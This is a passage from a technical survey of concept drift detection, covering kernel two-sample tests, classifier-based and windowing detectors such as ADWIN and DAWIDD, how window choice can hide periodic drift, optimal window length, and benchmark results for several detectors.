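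Weighted sums of the features can reveal such a change. In the boiler, the sum of the two features used to be either very high or very low and is now always in between. However, Hinder and colleagues report that randomly chosen sums work poorly in practice.

Checking pairs of variables isn't always enough either. In a 2019 example, Hinder and colleagues arrange two classes of points along the two diagonals of a square and then swap the labels. The mean, variance and distribution of each feature stay the same. If the classes are equally common and the points lie symmetrically, the joint distribution of any two of the three variables (the two coordinates and the label) also stays the same, so the drift shows only when all three are compared together.

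### Comparing whole observations with a kernel

The kernel two-sample test compares whole observations. It uses a kernel k(x, x′), a function that measures how similar two observations are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)),

which equals 1 for identical observations and approaches 0 as they move apart. The user chooses σ, which determines how quickly the similarity falls.

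Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are:

MMD(P,Q) = max_f |E_P[f(X)] − E_Q[f(X)]|.

The maximum covers a set of functions f that the kernel defines, with a limit on their size. Nobody has to search for the best function, because the square of the MMD has a simple estimate:

average similarity within the old window + average similarity within the new window − 2 × average similarity between the windows.

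Suppose each window contains four observations of the boiler. The old window has two with high temperature and high pressure and two with low temperature and low pressure. The new window has two with high temperature and low pressure and two with low temperature and high pressure. Let the similarity be 1 for identical observations and 0 for all others. Within each window, half of all pairs are identical, counting each observation's pair with itself, so the average similarity is 0.5. No observation in one window matches any in the other, so the average similarity between windows is 0 and the estimate is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0 = 1.

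The detector uses the permutation test from the lorry example to check whether 1 is a large value. There are 70 ways to split the eight observations into two groups of four. Six of these splits give a value of 1 and the rest give less, so the p-value is 6/70, or 0.09. If each window had twice as many observations in the same proportions, the p-value would be 6/12,870, or about 0.0005. For larger windows, the detector tries only a random selection of splits, and Hinder and colleagues used 2,500.

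If all observations are independent and come from the same distribution, every division of them into the two windows is equally likely, so the p-value is reliable whatever that distribution is. With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only when the two windows' distributions are identical, so given enough data, the test can detect any difference between them, including a change in correlation.

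### Training a classifier to tell old data from new

A detector can also label every observation in the old window −1 and every observation in the new window +1, then train a classifier to predict these labels. If the classifier does better than guessing on observations it was not trained on, the two windows must have different distributions.

The best possible accuracy is directly related to total variation distance. With windows of equal size, it equals

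½ × (1 + TV(P_old, P_new)).

If the share of lorries rises from 20% to 40%, the total variation distance between the windows is 0.2, so the best accuracy a classifier can achieve in telling them apart is 60%. It does this by assigning every lorry to the new window and every other vehicle to the old one. Suppose it assigns 60 of 100 fresh vehicles correctly, each equally likely to come from either window. Without drift, the probability of at least 60 correct answers would be about 3%.

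The detector D3 applies this idea to two sliding windows of equal size. Its default classifier is logistic regression, which separates the classes with a straight line or plane. D3 measures the classifier's performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random new observation scores higher than a random old one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

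The classifier determines which changes D3 can find. No straight line separates the boiler's old observations from its new ones, because they form the XOR pattern from an earlier section. In Hinder and colleagues' experiments, D3 with logistic regression did no better than guessing on the two datasets where only the correlation changed. On one of these, a nearest-neighbour classifier did better than the other models. On the other, where the drift affected only the corners of a square, a random forest did better than even some kernel methods when the drift was small. A decision tree can isolate a corner with two splits, whereas a Gaussian kernel blurs the corner's edges.

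### ADWIN: trying many splits

The detectors described so far split the data at a point chosen in advance, which is often not where the drift occurred. Suppose a window of 250 observations contains a drift after observation 200 that raises a model's error rate by 0.20. If the detector splits the window in the middle, only 50 of the 125 later observations come from the new concept, so the error rates of the two halves differ by 0.08. Splitting after observation 200 gives the full difference of 0.20. Although one part has only 50 observations, this difference is about twice as large relative to its random error.

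Adaptive windowing (ADWIN), which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced, tries many split points. Its input is a stream of numbers between 0 and 1, usually a model's errors. The window grows with each new observation. At every step, ADWIN considers the possible splits of the window into an older part with n₀ observations and a newer part with n₁. If the means of the two parts differ by at least ε_cut for any split, it drops the oldest observations until no split exceeds its bound. The bound is

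ε_cut = √[ln(4n/δ)/(2m)], where n = n₀ + n₁ and m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁).

The user chooses δ, which controls false alarms. For independent observations, ADWIN has two guarantees at each step:

- If the expected value has been constant throughout the window, ADWIN shortens the window with probability at most δ.
- If the expected values of the two parts differ by more than 2ε_cut for some split, ADWIN shortens the window with probability at least 1 − δ.

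Both follow from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average strays far from its expected value. For a given split, the measured difference between the means is off by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2mε²). When ε is ε_cut, this bound equals δ/(2n). There are fewer than n splits, so the probability of a false alarm at any of them is below δ/2, which is better than the guarantee. If the true difference exceeds 2ε_cut, the measured one can fall below ε_cut only if it is off by more than ε_cut, which again has probability at most δ/(2n).

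Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% for 1,000 observations and 30% afterwards, with errors arriving at exactly these rates, and let δ = 0.05. For the split at the change, the calculation is:

| Observations since the change | m | Difference between means | ε_cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.6 | 0.20 | 0.345 |
| 100 | 90.9 | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| 150 | 130.4 | 0.20 | 0.209 |
| 200 | 166.7 | 0.20 | 0.186 |

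ADWIN first shortened the window about 167 observations after the change, while DDM, the error monitor from the previous section, took about 104 in the same situation. If the stable period had lasted 10,000 observations, DDM would have needed about 308 and ADWIN about 173, because ADWIN can compare recent errors with older ones without averaging them together.

Smaller changes take much longer to detect. ADWIN also reacts to falls in the error rate, but if the rate had fallen from 20% to 10% after 1,000 observations, it would have needed nearly 1,600 more to detect the drop. Bifet and Gavaldà's practical version takes the variance of the data into account, which reduces the delay when errors are rare. They also developed a faster version, ADWIN2, which stores summaries instead of individual observations and checks only some of the splits.

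The window may still contain old data after ADWIN first shortens it. In the example with 1,000 stable observations, about 400 of them would still be in the window when 200 new observations have arrived after the change. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), which studies repeated choices between options whose rewards change, proves that the window's average approaches the current expected value despite such old data. The error is of order 1/√c after c steps, up to logarithmic factors. The paper also shows that, with high probability, ADWIN never shortens the window without a change at any step of a whole run, which is stronger than a guarantee for a single step.

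ADWIN monitors only a mean, so when its input is a model's errors, it can miss an outdated model, as other error monitors can.

### Testing whether data and time are dependent

Drift is equivalent to dependence between the data X and the observation time T, so a detector can test for dependence within a single window and doesn't need a split point. DAWIDD, by Hinder and colleagues, works this way. It attaches a time to every observation, or its position in the stream if the time is unknown, and then computes two matrices. K_X contains the similarity of every pair of observations and K_T the similarity of every pair of times. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) combines them:

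trace(K_X H K_T H), where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ.

Here n is the number of observations, I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones. Multiplying a matrix by H on both sides shifts its entries so that every row and column averages zero. The trace then equals the sum of the products of corresponding entries in the two shifted matrices. This sum is large if observations close in time also tend to be similar.

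The detector finds the p-value by repeatedly shuffling the times and recalculating the statistic. Suppose a window contains four cars followed by four lorries. Two vehicles have a similarity of 1 if they are of the same type and 0 otherwise, and two times d steps apart have a similarity of 2^(−d²). Of the 70 possible orders, only this one and its reverse give the highest statistic, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

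According to Hinder and colleagues, DAWIDD makes the fewest assumptions of the detectors in their survey. It can handle gradual and recurring drift, and even data that come from different computers and have no order in time. But it usually needs more data to reach the same certainty, and it takes longer to compute. On one benchmark, its 2019 forerunner SWIDD took 2.59 seconds, while ADWIN took 0.12. When observations arrive at regular intervals, DAWIDD can save time by computing the time matrix and its shuffled versions once and reusing them.

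SWIDD also adapts the length of its window. When its test detects dependence, it drops the oldest observations until the test no longer detects any. The printed pseudocode removes an observation before the first test, so a window that starts empty would never fill. Presumably the test should come first.

Other methods also analyse a single window. One trains a random forest to predict an observation's time from its data, which extends the classifier approach from two periods to continuous time. Kernel change-point detection divides the window into consecutive segments so that the observations within each are as similar as possible. It adds another boundary only if the segments become clearly more uniform. The method assumes a limited number of abrupt changes, but it also estimates when they happened.

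### What makes a detector correct

A detector can raise a false alarm or miss a drift. Hinder and colleagues found that most surveys did not formally define what a correct detector is, so they proposed definitions. They define a detector as a rule that takes any number of time-stamped observations and returns 1 for drift or 0 for no drift.

A detector is **surely drift-detecting** if it is almost certain to be right once it has enough data. For every drift process and every δ > 0, there must be a number N such that the detector gives the correct answer with probability greater than 1 − δ whenever the sample size n is greater than N. N may depend on the process.

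A detector is **valid** on a family of drift processes if

limsup_{n→∞} sup_{no drift} P(alarm) < inf_{drift} liminf_{n→∞} P(alarm).

In the limit of large samples, the left side is the highest probability of a false alarm over all drift-free processes in the family, and the right side is the lowest probability of detection over all processes in the family with drift. A detector is **universally valid** if this holds for the family of all drift processes.

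A detector that never raises an alarm has no false alarms, but it isn't valid because its probability of raising an alarm is zero whether or not there is drift. A test with a threshold of 0.05 is universally valid if, given enough data, its probability of detecting each drift approaches 1, which is above its 0.05 probability of a false alarm. It is not surely drift-detecting, because its probability of a false alarm stays at about 5% however much data it receives.

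Lowering the threshold as the sample grows can solve this problem. For example, a KS detector with n observations in each window could raise an alarm only if D > n^(−1/4). The probability of a false alarm is then roughly 2 exp(−√n), which approaches zero. The threshold eventually falls below any fixed gap between the two distributions, although it takes more than 10,000 observations per window to fall below a gap of 0.1. Hinder and colleagues note that choosing a suitable threshold can be difficult in practice.

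Hinder and colleagues describe validity as identifying drift correctly in most cases, but the formula requires much less. A detector that had a 1% chance of raising an alarm when there was no drift and a 2% chance when there was would be universally valid, although it would miss almost every drift. For monitoring, they therefore recommend a detector that is both universally valid and surely drift-detecting.

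The feature-wise KS test isn't universally valid, because when only the correlation between features changes, it detects the drift no more often than it raises false alarms. It is valid when every possible drift changes the distribution of at least one feature between the two windows. A two-sample test on whole observations can also miss drift, depending on where the windows are split, because some drifts give both windows the same average distribution. Hinder and colleagues consider DAWIDD universally valid.

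### Why some drifts are too small to detect

N has to depend on the process because no fixed sample size is enough for every drift. Suppose a detector has n observations from a new concept whose total variation distance from the old one is ε. One can pair each new observation with one from the old concept so that the two differ with probability only ε. All n pairs are then identical with probability at least 1 − nε, and in that case the detector gives the same answer with or without drift. Therefore

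P(alarm with drift) ≤ P(alarm without drift) + nε.

With 1,000 observations, a drift of size 0.00001 raises a detector's probability of an alarm by at most one percentage point, whatever its windows, kernel or classifier.

Smaller drift takes much more data to detect. Suppose lorries make up 20% of traffic in the old window, and we want a standard test for a difference between two proportions, with a significance threshold of 0.05, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase. Detecting an increase of ten percentage points requires about 290 vehicles in each window. An increase of one point requires about 25,600, and an increase of a tenth of a point about 2.5 million.

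Hinder and colleagues therefore concentrate on limiting false alarms. They argue that very small drifts usually do less harm, so missing one may matter less.

### Repeated tests and false alarms

Repeating a window test raises the chance of a false alarm, as it does for error monitors. With a threshold of 0.05, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, over 20 tests on separate data, and more than 99% over 100 tests. The probability rises more slowly when windows overlap, because they share most of their data, but a false alarm is still certain to occur eventually on an endless stream without drift.

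One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error probability equally among the tests. For 100 KS tests with 100 observations in each window, this raises the gap required for an alarm from 0.19 to about 0.29.

Another remedy is to run fewer tests. ShapeDD, which Hinder and colleagues also describe, computes the MMD between two neighbouring sliding windows at every step, but runs a permutation test only where it finds the triangle that an abrupt drift produces in the MMD over time. After such a drift, the true MMD rises in a straight line as the new concept fills the later window, peaks when the boundary between the windows reaches the moment of the drift, and falls in a straight line as the new concept fills the earlier window too. The triangle's height depends on the data, but its width depends only on the window length. Gradual drift and several drifts in quick succession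 distort the triangle.

Podkopaev, Blöbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing*, developed a test of dependence that allows checks at any time. If two variables X and Y are independent, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm is at most α. Like the risk monitor of Timans and colleagues, it places bets and raises an alarm when its wealth reaches a limit, here 1/α. Each bet uses two successive pairs of observations and pays

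½ [g(X₁,Y₁) + g(X₂,Y₂) − g(X₁,Y₂) − g(X₂,Y₁)],

where g is a function that the test has learned from earlier data. If X and Y are independent, swapping the two values of Y makes no difference on average, so the expected payoff is zero. If they are dependent, a suitable g gives a positive expected payoff, and the wealth grows exponentially. In a simulation with linearly related variables, the test outperformed a conventional HSIC test with a Bonferroni correction.

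This test can show whether blood results depend on the laboratory, if samples from different laboratories arrive in random order. It can't find drift over time if Y is the arrival time. Two successive observations nearly always come from the same or almost the same concept, so swapping their times changes almost nothing and the wealth does not tend to grow. A test for drift over time has to compare observations that are further apart in time.

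## What can a choice of windows hide or distort?

A window's distribution is an average of the concepts in force during it, and it may match none of them. *The Window Dilemma*, by Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, illustrates this with a stream of numbers whose distribution has variance 1 at every time step, while its mean rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 steps. The concepts at the two ends hardly overlap. If a detector splits the stream in the middle, the halves have means of 2.5 and 7.5 and variances of about 3.1, so neither half matches the concept at its end of the stream. The variance is higher because the rise in the mean within each half adds 5²/12, or about 2.1, to the original 1.

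| Split after step | Earlier window: mean, variance | Later window: mean, variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5, 1.1 | 5.5, 7.8 |
| 50 | 2.5, 3.1 | 7.5, 3.1 |
| 90 | 4.5, 7.8 | 9.5, 1.1 |

Moving the split makes one window more accurate and the other less accurate, but their means always differ by 5, half the true change. A detector could instead compare only the first ten steps with the last ten, whose means are 0.5 and 9.5, but it would ignore 80% of the data.

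Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl add that the choice of windows affects the measures of drift that Webb and colleagues proposed. In this example, the total variation distance is 0.84 between the two halves and almost exactly 1 between the first and last concepts. The path length is 0.84 with two windows and 3.3 with ten, and it approaches 4.0 as the windows shrink.

A detector would probably still raise an alarm here, since the two halves are clearly different. In other streams, averaging removes the difference altogether.

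### Drift that repeats with the window

Suppose lorries make up 30% of traffic from Monday to Friday and 10% at weekends, with the same number of vehicles every day. Any seven-day window contains five weekdays and two weekend days, so its share of lorries is (5 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1)/7, or 24.3%, whichever day it starts. Two adjacent seven-day windows therefore always have the same share of lorries, although the daily share changes twice a week.

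In their 2025 paper on undetected drift, Hinder and colleagues prove that adjacent sliding windows of equal length miss this kind of drift and no other. The theorem assumes unlimited data, evenly spread observation times, an endless stream, windows that move continuously, and a distance that is zero only for identical distributions. With windows of length l, the detector misses a drift exactly when the concept at time t + l is the same as at time t for all t, except for a set of times with probability zero.

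To see why, let f(t) be the probability of some set of outcomes at time t. The windows never differ if, for every t,

∫_{t−l}^{t} f(s) ds = ∫_{t}^{t+l} f(s) ds.

When both windows move forward slightly, the left side changes in proportion to f(t) − f(t−l) and the right side in proportion to f(t+l) − f(t). These two differences must be equal, so f changes by the same amount over each successive period of length l. A probability can't keep rising or falling by a fixed amount forever, so that amount is zero and f repeats with period l.

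Seven-day windows can also hide opposing trends in a stream that ends. If the share of lorries falls by one point from each Sunday to the next and rises by one point from each Monday to the next, adjacent windows still have equal averages.

For other reference windows, the undetected drifts are different:

| Reference window | Drift that the detector misses |
|---|---|
| Sliding, as long as the current window | The concept repeats every l |
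| Fixed | After the reference period, the concept repeats every l, with the same average as the reference |
| Growing | The concept changes in any way during the initial period, then stays constant at that period's average |

For example, the share of lorries could be 20% for 50 days, 40% for the next 50 and 30% after that. A detector whose growing reference starts with those 100 days would never find a difference, because they also average 30%. A detector with a growing reference could in principle detect the weekly cycle, but the difference shrinks as the reference gets longer. If recording starts on a Monday, the reference share is 26.0% after 10 days and 24.7% after 75, against 24.3% in the current week.

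These blind spots depend only on the windows, so more data or a better distance measure won't remove them. Detectors that move their windows only after a whole batch can also miss any change that repeats within every batch. For example, a detector that compares whole days can't show that mornings differ from evenings.

To check the theorem on finite data, Hinder and colleagues generated streams of 1,000 observations from two artificial distributions. In the settings below, the current window and the initial reference window each held 100 observations. They compared the windows with a kernel two-sample test and recorded the smallest p-value in each stream. The table gives the range that contained the middle 80% of these p-values across 500 runs.

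| Stream | Fixed reference | Growing reference | Sliding reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats every 100 observations | 0.28–0.63 | 0.00 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Changes during the first 100, then constant | 0.31–0.59 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.00 |
| Changes during the first 100, then repeats | 0.26–0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every high value is in a setting where the theorem predicts that the detector misses the drift. They are also higher than one would expect without drift, since the smallest of hundreds of p-values is usually low. They are probably this high because each pair of windows contained equal numbers of observations from each distribution, so chance produced less variation than the test allows for.

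A window can hide a cycle even when their lengths match only roughly. With windows of six and a half days, the weekly cycle makes the share of lorries differ by at most 1.5 percentage points between windows. A standard test would need about 12,300 vehicles per window to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With one-day windows, the share differs by 20 points between a Friday and a Saturday, and about 60 vehicles per window are enough.

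Hinder and colleagues suggest combining detectors, because a drift then goes unnoticed only if all of them miss it. Using windows of both five and seven days would reveal the weekly cycle, but not a daily one, which repeats a whole number of times in each window. Detectors that look for any change within a single window, such as DAWIDD, don't miss cycles for this reason.

In their 2023 survey, Hinder and colleagues warned that an unsuitable split can hide drift, but they also cited theoretical work suggesting that this isn't a problem in practice. For adjacent sliding windows, the later theorem supports that conclusion only for drift that does not repeat. This exception can matter in practice because many human activities follow daily or weekly cycles, and a day or a week is a natural choice of window length.

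### Leaks in a water network

A choice of windows can usefully hide changes that nobody needs to detect. *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages* (Vaquet, Hinder and Hammer, 2024) treats a leak in a water distribution network as concept drift. Small leaks are particularly hard to detect. Pressure readings also drift a great deal for reasons unrelated to leaks, because demand for water varies between day and night and between weekdays and weekends.

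Hinder and colleagues applied ShapeDD, which compares two adjacent sliding windows, to pressure data with one marked leak. It flagged weekends when the windows were one day long, but mainly the leak when they were one week long. They also tried windows of six and a half days to show that this difference did not come from an instability in the algorithm.

This result agrees with the theorem. A one-day window averages out the daily cycle but not the weekly one, while a one-week window averages out both. A leak persists, so the weeks before and after it starts differ. But this is a single example, and a public holiday would also break the weekly pattern. The one-week window also delays the alarm, because ShapeDD's signal peaks a week after the leak starts instead of a day after.

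### How long should a window be?

Even without cycles, a window can be too short or too long. Suppose we estimate the current share of lorries from the latest n vehicles, and the share changes by at most Δ with each vehicle. The sampling error is then roughly 1/√n, and the error from outdated observations, or staleness, is at most about Δn. Their sum is

E(n) = 1/√n + Δn.

Setting the derivative, −1/(2n^(3/2)) + Δ, to zero gives

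n = (1/(2Δ))^(2/3).

For Δ = 0.0001, the best n is 5,000^(2/3), or about 290.

| Window length n | Sampling error | Staleness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.141 | 0.005 | 0.146 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 290 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| 3,000 | 0.018 | 0.300 | 0.318 |

The figures are rough. The average observation is only half as old as the window, which halves the staleness, and the standard error of a share is at most 0.5/√n. Using these values halves both terms, so the best n stays the same. Minimising the mean squared error instead would give a best n of about 370.

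At the best window length, the total error is about 1.9Δ^(1/3). More data can't reduce it further, because the additional observations are older. If the drift were eight times slower, the best window would be four times as long, but the error would only halve.

### Bounds for learning a model

The same trade-off applies to training a model. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, measure the difference between two distributions by their discrepancy, the largest change in risk for any model in the hypothesis class. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

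current risk ≤ average training loss + 2R + average discrepancy + M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Here n is the number of training observations and M is the largest possible loss. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random noise. The average discrepancy compares each past distribution with the current one.

Earlier bounds used the L₁ distance, which is twice the total variation distance. Mohri and Muñoz Medina object that this distance ignores the models and the loss, can be large when learning is easy, and is hard to estimate from samples. However, the discrepancy is still a worst-case measure. Hinder and colleagues (2022) show that for kernel-based binary classifiers it equals a maximum mean discrepancy, which is closely related to the statistic in popular unsupervised detectors. The discrepancy can therefore be large even if the best decision boundary has not moved.

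If successive distributions have a discrepancy of at most Δ, an observation of age k contributes at most kΔ to the error from drift, and the average over a window of n observations is at most (n + 1)Δ/2. This error counts twice, because drift can make the chosen model look better than it is and the best one look worse. With VC dimension d, the excess risk of the trained model is therefore at most about √(d/n) + nΔ, apart from constants. The window length that minimizes this bound is proportional to (d/Δ²)^(1/3), and the resulting bound is proportional to (dΔ)^(1/3). Linear classifiers in the plane have d = 3, so with Δ = 0.0001 the best window is about 420 observations, compared with about 290 for d = 1.

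According to *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024), in the 1990s Long proved that this rate was achievable, and Barve and Long proved that no method can improve on it in general. Most of this work assumed that the learner knows how fast the distribution drifts or can draw several observations from each distribution.

### Choosing the length without knowing the drift

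*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) removed both assumptions. Its algorithm starts with a window containing only the latest observation. At each step, it computes the discrepancy between the latest r observations and the latest 2r. If this is at most 4S(r), where S(r) is a bound on the sampling error that shrinks roughly like 1/√r, the window doubles. Otherwise the algorithm stops and returns r.

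Suppose the measured discrepancy between the two windows is greater than 4S(r). Sampling error can account for at most 2S(r) of it, so the true discrepancy is greater than 2S(r). At least one of the windows must then differ from the current concept by more than S(r). Any longer window therefore contains concepts that differ from the current one by more than the sampling error of r observations.

Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of

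min_r [√(d/r) + largest discrepancy between the current concept and any of the last r],

apart from a very small additional term. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound for every algorithm.

An adaptive learner can do much better than one that relies on a known Δ. In one example, labels in two small regions switch back and forth, so the distribution changes by Δ at every step, but no earlier distribution differs from the current one by more than Δ. A learner that knows only Δ would use about Δ^(−2/3) observations and have an error of order Δ^(1/3), or about 0.05 for Δ = 0.0001. The adaptive learner can use the whole history, and its error approaches the order of Δ.

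The guarantee holds only up to constant factors, and these are large. For a single share, the latest r observations and the latest 2r can differ by at most 0.5, because half of the longer window is the shorter one. With standard bounds on sampling error and a failure probability of 5%, 4S(r) stays above 0.5 until r exceeds 1,024. Given enough data, the algorithm would therefore never choose fewer than 2,048 observations, even where 290 would be best. The discrepancy is also hard to compute for many model classes.

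In *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025) obtain a similar guarantee without choosing a window. Their simplest version uses Haar wavelets. It starts with the average of all the data and adds a series of corrections. The first is the difference between the average of the latest half and the overall average, the second is the difference between the averages of the latest quarter and the latest half, and so on. The method shrinks each correction by an amount that depends on the noise, and sets any correction smaller than that amount to zero. If 16 readings average 20 degrees, the latest 8 average 21 and the latest 4 average 21.1, the method might keep most of the 1-degree correction and drop the 0.1-degree one.

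More complex wavelets can follow trends, which a plain average could track only with a very short window. In Baby and colleagues' experiments, these wavelets gave more accurate estimates of the latest value than earlier methods did. For binary classification, the wavelet approach needs one training run, while Mazzetto and Upfal's method needs a number of runs that grows with the logarithm of the sample size.

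Researchers have also adapted the choice of window to particular fields. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) applies the stability principle from an earlier section by choosing the longest recent window that shows no significant shift when compared with any shorter one. For business process logs, *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from biodiversity research, extending a window until it covers enough of the estimated range of activities. This addresses whether the window is long enough, but not directly whether it is out of date.

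### Is drift detection "ill-posed"?

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl conclude that drift detection is "ill-posed". In their view, an alarm shows at most that the selected windows look different, not that the concept has changed. Real streams rarely come with a record of when drift occurred, so there is usually no way to check whether an alarm was correct. Better predictions after an alarm don't confirm it either, because retraining on recent data can improve a model whether or not the concept changed.

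When observations are independent, two windows can have different underlying distributions only if there is drift. A poor choice of windows can hide drift or distort its size and timing, but it cannot create drift. False alarms come from sampling error, and a permutation test limits how often they occur in a single comparison, even if nobody ever learns which alarms were false.

A choice of windows can also hide drift. By the equivalence theorem, drift always makes some pair of windows differ, but a detector may not compare that pair. In four weeks of traffic that start on a Monday, lorries make up 30% of vehicles in the first five days and 23% in the remaining 23 days. A detector with adjacent seven-day windows never compares these two periods. In 2019, Hinder and colleagues described a similar case in which the mean follows a sine wave and each window covers whole cycles. They noted that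 trying many splits, as ADWIN does, solves the problem but takes considerable computing time.

Mathematicians usually call a problem well-posed if it has a solution, has only one, and small changes in the data change the solution only slightly. The question of whether a drift process has drift has exactly one answer. With enough independent observations, a suitable detector finds that answer with a probability as close to 1 as desired, but no fixed sample size is enough for every drift. The question fails the third condition because even the smallest drift changes the answer from "no" to "yes". The distance between the distributions of two given windows changes only slightly when the distributions do, so asking how much they differ avoids this problem.

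Windowing can produce apparent drift when observations depend on one another and only one run is available. Hinder and colleagues showed in 2023 that a window then mostly reflects that particular run. Two windows of a machine's temperature can therefore differ even if the distribution over all possible runs has not drifted.

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl object to the present use of drift detection as a yes-or-no signal, though they accept that the theory of drift remains valid and still see a point in detecting it. Some drift is irrelevant to the task, and an alarm alone doesn't distinguish it from drift that matters, so they call for methods that also describe where and how the data have changed.

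## How well do detectors find drift, and does finding it help?

Studies often take better predictions after a model adapts to a detector's alarms as evidence that the alarms matched real changes in the distribution, but either can happen without the other. After the housing crisis changed the news, for example, an alarm would be correct, but a new news filter would be no better than the old one. Retraining on recent data can also help even if the alarm was false.

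### Streams with known drift times

To check a detector's alarm, researchers need to know when the distribution changed, but records of real streams rarely include this. A known event, such as the opening of a new electricity market, suggests one date but doesn't rule out other changes. *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) used 11 real-world streams, only one of which had both exact drift times and stable periods between them. *AIBL* (2026), which tests a learning method on the Australian electricity data, reports no recovery times because nobody has marked the drifts in that stream.

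In synthetic streams, the researcher sets the drift times, but the data are usually much simpler than real data. Hinder and colleagues trained models on 400 observations from one concept, then added 200 from another. The added data usually made the models worse on synthetic streams with real drift, but improved them more often than not on the real-world streams whose drift they had not exaggerated. Experiments on synthetic streams alone would overstate the value of discarding old data, which is the usual response to an alarm.

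Semi-synthetic data are real observations with a change injected at a known time. One easy way to inject a change is to swap some labels, but the resulting drift may be unlike any that occurs naturally. Hinder and colleagues instead divide a real stream into batches, train a model on each, and use every model to label every batch, so three batches give nine combinations of inputs and labelling model. Changing the model while keeping the same inputs produces only real drift, and changing the inputs while keeping the same model produces only virtual drift. Inaccurate models make the resulting data less realistic.

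### What counts as a correct alarm

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets, including the electricity data. In each trial they shuffled a dataset, picked a random moment between 50% and 80% of the way through, and altered the data from then on in one of four ways:

| Injected drift | What happens after the chosen moment | Effect on the distribution |
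|---|---|---|
| Feature filtering | Observations above the old median of one feature disappear | P(X) changes, but P(Y\|X) stays the same for the inputs that remain |
| Feature permutation | The features change places | P(X) changes, and usually P(Y\|X) too |
| Class prior | Some observations of one class disappear at random | P(Y) changes, but P(X\|Y) stays the same |
| Label swap | One class receives the label of another | P(Y\|X) changes, but P(X) stays the same |

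The experiment included 50 trials for each dataset and type of drift. When the drift was gradual, the probability that an observation was altered rose steadily from 0 to 1 over 500 to 2,500 observations. A Hoeffding tree predicted each label and then learned from it, and most of the detectors monitored its errors. The tree was never reset after an alarm, so the experiment measured only how well detectors find drift.

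If a drift starts at d_s and ends at d_e, an alarm is correct when it falls in the acceptance window

[d_s − δ_pre, d_e + δ_max].

The allowance δ_pre is for streams in which some warning sign precedes the drift. It is zero here because the drifts are generated at random, so no warning sign can precede them. For the electricity data, δ_max is 2,500 observations, or 52 days at one observation every half hour. A gradual drift in that dataset also lasts 2,500 observations, so the window for a gradual drift is twice as long.

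The main metrics are:

precision = correct alarms / all alarms

recall = detected drifts / all drifts

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a detector raises five alarms in a stream with one drift, and only one falls in the window, its precision is 0.2, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.33. Several alarms in the same window all count as correct, which inflates the precision of a detector that raises several alarms for the same drift.

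Two other metrics are the false-alarm rate and the normalised detection time. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms per fixed number of observations. The normalised detection time is the average delay between the start of a drift and its detection, divided by δ_max. It leaves out missed drifts, so a detector can score very well by finding only the easiest ones. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore recommend reading it together with recall.

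Choosing a detector's settings, such as its threshold and window length, on the test stream also makes its results look too good. For each of seven datasets, Cerqueira and colleagues tried 30 random configurations of each detector on the other six, kept the one with the best average F1, and tested it on the dataset left out. Tuning improved the median F1 of most detectors.

### Results of the 2026 benchmark

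The table gives the average F1 for abrupt drift. SEED and STEPD did best overall. SEED compares the error rates in two parts of a window, as ADWIN does, and STEPD compares a model's recent accuracy with its earlier accuracy. ABCD can monitor errors or input features, and ABCD(X) is the version that monitors features. GMA tracks a moving average of the errors.

| Detector | Feature filtering | Feature permutation | Class prior | Label swap |
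|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ABCD | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ADWIN | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| DDM | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| GMA | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| ABCD(X) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Most of these scores are low. A detector that ignored the data and raised alarms at short, regular intervals would find every drift, and about 5.5% of its alarms would fall in the window by luck, averaged over the seven datasets. Its F1 would be about 0.10. DDM scores higher than this on two types of drift and lower on the other two. GMA found nearly every drift, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct, so they gave almost no information about when the drift occurred.

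Gradual drift was harder to find. Each cell below gives precision, followed by recall in brackets.

| Detector | Feature filtering | Feature permutation | Class prior | Label swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.09 (0.19) | 0.33 (0.87) | 0.13 (0.27) | 0.23 (0.59) |
| STEPD | 0.11 (0.19) | 0.33 (0.84) | 0.16 (0.28) | 0.23 (0.54) |
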